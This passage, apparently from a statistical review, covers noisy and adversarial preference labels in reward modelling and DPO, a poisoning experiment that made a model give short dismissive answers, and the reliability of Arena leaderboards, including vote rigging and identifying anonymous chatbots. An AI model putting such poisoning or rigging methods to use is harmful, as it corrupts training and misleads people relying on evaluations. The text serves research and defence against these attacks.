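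The correction amplifies noise. In effect, it applies the formula that Suh and colleagues use for shares of wins to each single label, which multiplies the random part of the loss's slope by 1/(1 − 2ε) but leaves the curvature unchanged. For equally good responses, the standard error therefore grows by exactly this factor, and the data needed grows by its square, as it does for items. For HH-RLHF with 4,096 features, the error of 0.32 from the previous section becomes 0.53 at 20% reversals and 1.6 at 40%. When one response is better than the other, the standard error grows even faster, because reversals also make the results less predictable.

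Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses

β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

as the reward of response y to prompt x. Here π and π₀ are the probabilities of the response under the new and the original model, and β is a positive constant. For policies that are linear in d features on the log scale, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the weights is at most of order √(d/N) / (1 − 2ε), with further factors for β and the range of rewards.

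They tested the losses on writing positive film reviews, using 10,000 training pairs and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The table shows the average reward after they reversed 40% of the labels. With clean labels, both training methods reached 0.99.

| Training method | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

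Smoothing made DPO worse but helped the separate reward model. The test favours the correction because the reversals were random and equally likely for every pair. The true reversal rate in HH-RLHF is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues assumed 10%. The corrected loss raised a language model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing.

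A single rate of label reversal is unlikely to fit real data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance that a label is reversed as depending on the prompt and the two responses. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement.

### Estimating outliers one by one

As in robust HodgeRank, Bukharin and colleagues give each comparison a penalised error term δ_i. The probability of the observed label becomes σ(t_i + δ_i), and the penalty is λ|δ_i|. For given rewards, the best value is

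δ_i = max{log(1/λ − 1) − t_i, 0}.

Substituting this back into the loss shows that the method limits each label's influence. In the ordinary loss, a label pulls on the reward difference with strength 1 − σ(t), and this method caps that strength at λ. With λ = 0.3, a label that contradicts a reward difference of 3 pulls with strength 0.3 instead of 0.95.

The formula also shows why the share of flagged labels, which depends on λ, is a poor estimate of the error rate. With λ = 0.3, the method flags every comparison with t below 0.85, including close ones where the model's prediction matches the label.

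For a finite set of m prompt–response combinations, Bukharin and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in the reward differences is at most of order

(s + m) / N,

where s is the number of outliers and the rewards and error terms are bounded. The rate is the same as for clean data if s is no larger than m. If outliers make up a fixed share of the data, s/N does not shrink. However, the theorem sets the penalty to the equivalent of λ = 1. The strength 1 − σ(t) never reaches 1, so every estimated δ_i is then zero. The theorem is therefore really a bound for the ordinary MLE with limited rewards, and it does not show that the outlier terms help.

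The evidence that outlier terms help is experimental. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters and had another model judge its responses against those of the starting model. Adding outlier terms to DPO raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. These improvements are modest evidence, because with 800 test prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. In simulated robot control, adding outlier terms improved results in 26 of 27 combinations of task and label noise.

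### When someone chooses the false labels

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect a fixed dataset of N comparisons and change the responses and labels in up to a share ε of them. The method alternates between choosing the (1 − ε)N comparisons that a linear reward explains best and refitting the reward to them. It then selects a policy using techniques that also tolerate corrupted data.

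Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study the easier case where the attacker changes only labels. Without any filtering, the root-mean-square error in the reward differences is at most of order

√ε + √(d/N),

multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The second term is the usual sampling error and shrinks with more data, but the first does not. With 4,096 features and 5% false labels, the two terms are equal at about 82,000 comparisons. For HH-RLHF they are 0.22 and 0.16, so even unlimited data would reduce their sum only from 0.38 to 0.22.

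The square root arises because an attacker can concentrate on a feature that few honest comparisons cover. Suppose only a fraction ε of the pairs provide information about this feature, and all their labels are false. The learned reward can then be wrong by a constant amount on those pairs, so its root-mean-square error is of order √ε. No estimator can avoid this without better coverage.

The damage to the final policy also depends on coverage. The table shows how the corruption term in the proven bounds depends on ε, leaving out all other factors.

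| Assumption about the data | Corruption term | Value at ε = 5% | Cut in ε needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All feature directions covered | about ε | 0.05 | 2 times |
| Directions relevant to the target policy covered, labels changed (Zhou and colleagues) | √ε | 0.22 | 4 times |
| Similar coverage, labels and responses changed (Mandal and colleagues) | ε^(1/4) | 0.47 | 16 times |

Mandal and colleagues also reach √ε under a different coverage condition. The near-linear rate in the first row has a large constant, which makes it weaker than it looks. In the version by Zhou and colleagues, the term is ε divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is at most 1/d under their scaling, where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features and ε = 5%, the term is at least 204.8, far too large to be useful. They conjecture that this dependence is optimal but have no matching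 lower bound.

They also found that an earlier proof by Mandal and colleagues missed a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The July 2026 version includes an exponential factor.

Correcting for random reversals can make poisoning worse. Some systems protect annotators' privacy by reversing labels at random with a known probability, here denoted ε. If an attacker changes labels after this step, the correction multiplies the effect of the false labels by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.67 when ε is 20%. If the attack comes first, the random reversals weaken the effect of the false labels and the correction only restores it to its original size, so the corruption term in the bound does not grow.

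### Repairing a table of preferences

Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, try to repair the comparisons before training. For each prompt, they build a matrix of the log-odds that each response beats each other response. Under the BTL model, the entry for i and j is θ_i − θ_j, so the matrix has rank 2 and two columns determine all the others. False results in a few entries usually raise the rank. The algorithm fills in missing entries, then splits the matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part that contains the suspected false results.

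One synthetic test involved ranking 15 responses to a single prompt, which form 105 pairs. The algorithm recovered the matrix exactly with 10% of the pairs corrupted, or with about 40% missing. With 10% corrupted and another 10% missing, the relative error was about 1%. Adding 15 artificial responses that were known to be bad let it tolerate 40% corruption. In another test with 500 items, it had a lower ranking error than maximum likelihood, Rank Centrality and Borda counting.

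The test with 15 responses started from exact probabilities, so it left out the noise of real votes. The proof's conditions are also far from practical. With n responses, it allows fewer than n/1,024 false entries per response even in the best case, so with 1,000 responses it allows none. For 15 responses and at most 10% of pairs in the wrong order, it requires at least three billion votes per pair.

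Nguyen and colleagues also measured how poisoned data affects a language model. They took responses to 80 prompts, with preferences derived from another model's ratings, then added dismissive responses and used falsified comparisons to move them up the rankings. After DPO training, the model's win rate against a strong reference model was 8.2% with the original data, 0% with the poisoned data and 10.8% with the repaired data. The poisoned model mostly gave short, dismissive answers. Poisoning can therefore ruin a model trained on a small dataset, but this attack affected every prompt, and the repair used a full table of preferences for each one.

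### What reversed labels do in practice

Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing up to half of the labels. The average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The BTL model predicts that this difference halves at 25% when the true differences are small.

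Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, although it ranked the two responses differently in 11% of pairs. Its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% of the labels reversed and fell to chance only at 50%. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

The reversed labels also made the reward models worse at choosing responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the pick improved on a random response, and at 50% it was no better. Even then, the reward model's own score for its pick rose when it had more responses to choose from. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the test shows how far the picks moved from that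 model's preferences, not directly from people's.

It is less clear which errors do the most harm. Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences changed 23%. But in Bukharin and colleagues' robot tests, reversing the clearest quarter of the labels reduced performance under the ordinary loss to between 8% and 21% of what the true reward achieved. The likelihood gives more influence to surprising labels, which fits the robot results better than it fits Wu's.

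### What one label per pair cannot reveal

The filters for colluding voters and false pairs described in the earlier section need repeated answers or cycles of comparisons. HH-RLHF has no cycles because each response appears in only one comparison. Some public datasets have several labels per pair, including the four used in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which are MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. Together they have about 77,000 pairs after preprocessing.

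Labeling fewer pairs several times each need not reduce accuracy much. For a linear reward, three labels on each of N/3 random pairs give as much Fisher information on average as one label on each of N pairs, as long as the smaller set still covers the features. If 20% of labels are independent errors, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. But telling honest disagreement from false labels requires evidence other than more labels on the same pair, such as each labeler's answers to many questions or a careful review of some labels.

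Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal errors either. Wu secretly swapped the response people had chosen for the one they had rejected, then asked why they had preferred it. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials. Errors are also not always independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in an annotator's state during the work could systematically distort labels. Averaging that person's answers would not remove such a bias.

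Shared features partly make up for the lack of repeated comparisons, because outlier terms and trimming can check each label against similar comparisons. This works for isolated mistakes, but it can also discount the labels of a minority with consistent tastes, a risk that Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. If most labels on a narrow topic are false, the fitted reward will match them, so both methods will keep them even when false labels are rare in the dataset as a whole.

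## How far can a leaderboard of language models built from votes be trusted?

A leaderboard built from votes can reliably separate strong chatbots from much weaker ones, but it often can't separate neighbours near the top. On Arena, the best-known public leaderboard, the first two chatbots were 7 points apart in November 2026, so voters would prefer the leader about 51% of the time. Establishing such a small lead takes around 10,000 votes that compare the two directly. More votes reduce the random error, but they don't correct for coordinated voting or for a mix of prompts that doesn't match a particular user's needs.

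### From votes to win probabilities

Visitors to Arena enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous chatbots, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site reveals the names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on named chatbots do not count towards the ranking. The site started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became a company called LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026, according to *Arena (AI platform)*. On 22 November 2026, the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 9,241,799 votes and 427 chatbots.

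The site originally used Elo ratings, which change after every vote. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, announced in the post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it was switching to fitting the BTL model to all votes at once, which made the ratings more stable. The scores are maximum-likelihood estimates. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that the fit counts each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss. A tie is therefore worth half a win to each side, so the win probabilities below include half of the ties.

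To bring the scores into the range of chess ratings, Arena multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000. The published margins of error fit this description only if the coefficients use base-10 logarithms. A displayed difference of d points then means a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

and one unit of the score θ equals about 174 points.

| Difference in points | Chance that the higher-rated chatbot wins | Direct votes needed for a lead of two standard errors |
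|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 483,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 9,900 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 34 | 54.9% | 420 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 52 |

In November 2026, the first and fifteenth chatbots were 34 points apart, so voters would still prefer the fifteenth about 45% of the time.

### How many votes settle a lead?

In large samples, the error in a fitted score is approximately normal, as Gao, Shen and Zhang showed, because it adds up many small contributions from individual votes. For the MLE, a 95% confidence interval for the score of chatbot i is therefore

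estimated score ± 1.96/√I_i,

where I_i is the Fisher information in all of its comparisons.

When a chatbot faces opponents of similar strength, N votes provide information of N/4 about its score, so the margin of error is about 681/√N points. This gives ±20 for 1,111 votes, and LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) shows ±21 for a chatbot with that many. LMArena used to find these margins with a bootstrap, which refits the scores to many random resamples of the votes, but now calculates them directly from a formula.

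Suppose voters prefer one chatbot to another 51% of the time. After N direct votes, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.5/√N, so the true lead of 0.01 over 50% equals two standard errors when N is 10,000. Even then, the observed lead has only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors, because the observed share is as likely to be below 51% as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 20,000 votes.

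For any two chatbots on a leaderboard, most votes don't compare them directly. Suppose voters never compare the two with each other, only with chatbots of similar strength whose scores are already accurate. Each of the two then needs 20,000 votes to estimate the difference in their scores as precisely as 10,000 direct votes would.

In November 2026, chatbots had an average of about 43,000 votes each. The 7-point difference between the top two would be about three standard errors if each had that many votes, but less than one if each had 3,000. New chatbots often have far fewer votes than average, since Arena can list a chatbot after 1,000.

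A study reported by the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every chatbot had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new chatbot could look stronger than it was. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, uneven vote counts cause little bias in any one score, but chatbots with few votes have the largest errors, so they are more likely to land at the top or bottom. In the LMArena table from December 2025, which covered 52,096 votes, the first-place chatbot had only 179 votes and a margin of error of ±47 points.

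### From scores to ranks

A chatbot's rank depends on the errors in every chatbot's score, so an interval for its own score does not directly give an interval for its rank. Arena reports a "rank spread" for each chatbot, which ran from 1 to 38 for the December leader. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of rivals whose whole interval lies above the chatbot's interval. The worst is one plus the number of rivals whose interval reaches above the bottom of the chatbot's interval.

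For a single pair, this rule is stricter than the usual test. Two equally wide 95% intervals don't overlap only if the scores differ by more than 2.77 standard errors of the difference, compared with 1.96 for the usual test. But the rule doesn't adjust for the number of chatbots compared. Among 100 equally strong chatbots with equally wide intervals, about 28 of the 4,950 pairs would have non-overlapping intervals by chance.

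Fan, Lou and colleagues, who proposed the two-step spectral estimator, also developed a bootstrap for computing confidence intervals for ranks, such as the rank of one chatbot. These intervals are valid in large samples.

1. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the error in the score difference between this chatbot and each rival.
2. Multiply every vote's contribution by its own random number from a standard normal distribution, and add up the results for each rival. This imitates the errors in all the differences at once, including the way they vary together.
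3. Record the largest of these simulated errors, measured in standard errors. Repeat many times to find the value c that 95% of the largest errors stay below.
4. Count the rivals that are more than c standard errors ahead and those that are more than c behind. With a rivals ahead and b behind among n chatbots, the rank is between a + 1 and n − b.

For a single rival, c is 1.96, but for 426 rivals it can reach 3.85, so Arena's rule can produce rank spreads that are too narrow. Refitting the scores to resampled votes and recording the ranks would not fix this, because resampled votes vary around the estimated gaps rather than the true ones. This can make nearly tied chatbots look more clearly separated than they are.

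### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They used a linear approximation to find the most influential votes, removed them, and refitted the scores exactly. The exact refit confirms every change of leader they report, but the search can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

| Data | Comparisons removed to change the leader | Share |
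|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Chatbots with web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert judgements | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena data came from an older public release in which two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places. The second-place version had lost the two influential votes to the chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing those losses put it first. Removing three votes was enough to change the top five.

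These results mostly reflect how close the leaders were. If a chatbot has 4,000 votes, removing one vote changes its score by at most about 0.2 points, while the standard error is about 6 points. A lead that removing two votes would reverse is therefore far too small to be statistically meaningful.

The percentages are also tiny because they are calculated from all votes, including those that do not involve the leaders. Suppose that the leader wins 51% of its votes against equally strong rivals and takes part in 0.5% of all votes. Removing wins equal to 2% of its votes would eliminate the lead. Those wins make up only 0.01% of all votes, and this percentage stays the same however many votes the site collects.

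The likelihood described earlier, which allows for randomly reversed answers, would give less influence to surprising losses like these two. MT-bench was the only chatbot dataset where changing the leader required removing more than 1% of the comparisons. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully designed questions may explain this, but MT-bench also compared only six chatbots, so the leader may have been further ahead.

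### Rigged and careless votes

Huang and colleagues also describe earlier research on manipulation. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. Hiding the chatbots' names gives limited protection, because attackers could accurately identify a chatbot from its answers, according to *Exploring and mitigating adversarial manipulation of voting-based leaderboards* (2025).

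A small number of false votes can change a chatbot's rank. Suppose a chatbot has won half of 3,000 honest votes against equally strong opponents. Adding 100 false wins raises its share to 51.6% and its score by 11 points. In November 2026, an extra 11 points would have moved the chatbot in eighth place to third. If the chatbot appeared in 2% of Arena's contests, or "battles", an attacker would need about 5,000 battles to meet it 100 times, so limits on voting help.

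Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 the site began removing votes from users whose voting patterns were statistically unusual, with the stated aim of filtering out arbitrary votes. A user who votes honestly except when one particular chatbot appears may be much harder to detect than one who votes arbitrarily.

Honest voters can be biased too. In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and chatbots had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the chatbot that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the BTL fit, but such terms can correct only for biases that Arena has identified.

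### Publishing only the best variant

Developers can gain an advantage without any false votes by testing several variants of a chatbot anonymously and releasing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million battles and 243 chatbots. For January to March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also had chatbots on the leaderboard.

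The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the variants are identical. With 3,000 votes per variant, each score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The highest score among 27 identical variants would average about two standard errors, or 13 points, above their true score.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other chatbots between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals overlap. The difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, but a developer who is allowed to choose the higher score benefits from this noise.

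The two sides disagree about how large the advantage is. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and put it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The 11-point gain is close to the 14 points expected from noise alone.

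However, variants usually differ in quality, and those differences remain after new votes come in. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points. The best performer in testing would then score about 33 points above the average variant, of which 28 would be real and 5 noise. LMArena sees the real part as a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best chatbot. Singh and colleagues object that only some developers seemed to know about this option, and that repeated testing favours variants that suit Arena's voters but may not be better for other uses.

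LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested chatbots as "preliminary" until they had enough votes from after release. If the votes from before release stay in the fit, a chatbot with 3,000 votes from before release and 2,000 from after would still have 60% of its original bias from noise.

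According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test as many variants as the system's capacity allows and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every result and limiting developers to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena also has a financial interest in private testing. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluations bring in $100 million a year at the current rate. Its customers include developers that it ranks.

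### Unequal numbers of battles

In early 2025, Singh and colleagues found that the most frequently shown chatbots from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles. The highest rate for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena explained that it showed the best chatbots more often to improve visitors' experience.

Collecting ten times as many votes for a chatbot makes its confidence interval about a third as wide, but does not raise its expected score if the BTL model is correct. If the model is wrong, the choice of opponents can change the ranking. Arena therefore reweights the votes and says that its scores remain unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. That claim is too strong, because reweighting cannot supply results for pairs that never met, such as a new chatbot and one that Arena retired years earlier. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 chatbots had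 almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now publishes a list of all the chatbots it retires.

More battles also give developers more prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

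LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. A high correlation across existing chatbots does not guarantee that training on Arena data would raise both scores equally, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of an advantage on the leaderboard.

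### Rankings for separate tasks

An overall score depends on the prompts that visitors write. The battles inside ordinary chats involve longer and harder prompts and more coding, so including them changes what the score measures. Ranking models separately for each task avoids this problem but leaves fewer votes for each ranking. Arena's Expert category contains 5.5% of prompts. If it also receives 5.5% of votes, its confidence intervals would be about four times as wide as the overall ones.

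Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, propose sharing information between tasks. They arrange the scores in a table with a row for each task and a column for each chatbot, and assume the table has low rank. In effect, each chatbot has a few hidden abilities, which each task weights differently. Votes on mathematics can then help estimate scores for coding if both tasks depend on the same abilities.

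With ten tasks and 30 chatbots, fitting a separate BTL model to each task means estimating 290 independent numbers, while a table of rank 2 has only 74 independent numbers. If the table does have rank 2, using that fact should cut the average squared error by a factor of about four, which would make the intervals about half as wide.

The method divides the votes into three parts. It uses the first to fit the whole table, with a penalty that favours low rank, the second to re-estimate each chatbot's abilities, and the third to re-estimate the weights for each task. The last two steps are necessary because the first controls only the average error over the table.

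Li and colleagues then use a bootstrap with random multipliers, like that of Fan, Lou and colleagues, to compute confidence intervals for the ranks. For each task, they label every chatbot as in the top K, outside it, or unresolved at the chosen confidence level. They tested the method on Arena data for ten tasks and 30 leading chatbots. It identified the top K more accurately than separate BTL fits when votes were scarce, and left fewer cases unresolved.

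The theory assumes that, within each task, every pair of chatbots has the same chance of being compared, up to a constant factor. This fails on a leaderboard where many older chatbots are no longer compared with new ones, so the guarantee is more relevant to a group of current chatbots. The low-rank assumption can also fail if one task requires an ability that the others do not. Sharing information across tasks would then pull that task's ranking towards the others, and the intervals could be too narrow because they ignore this error.
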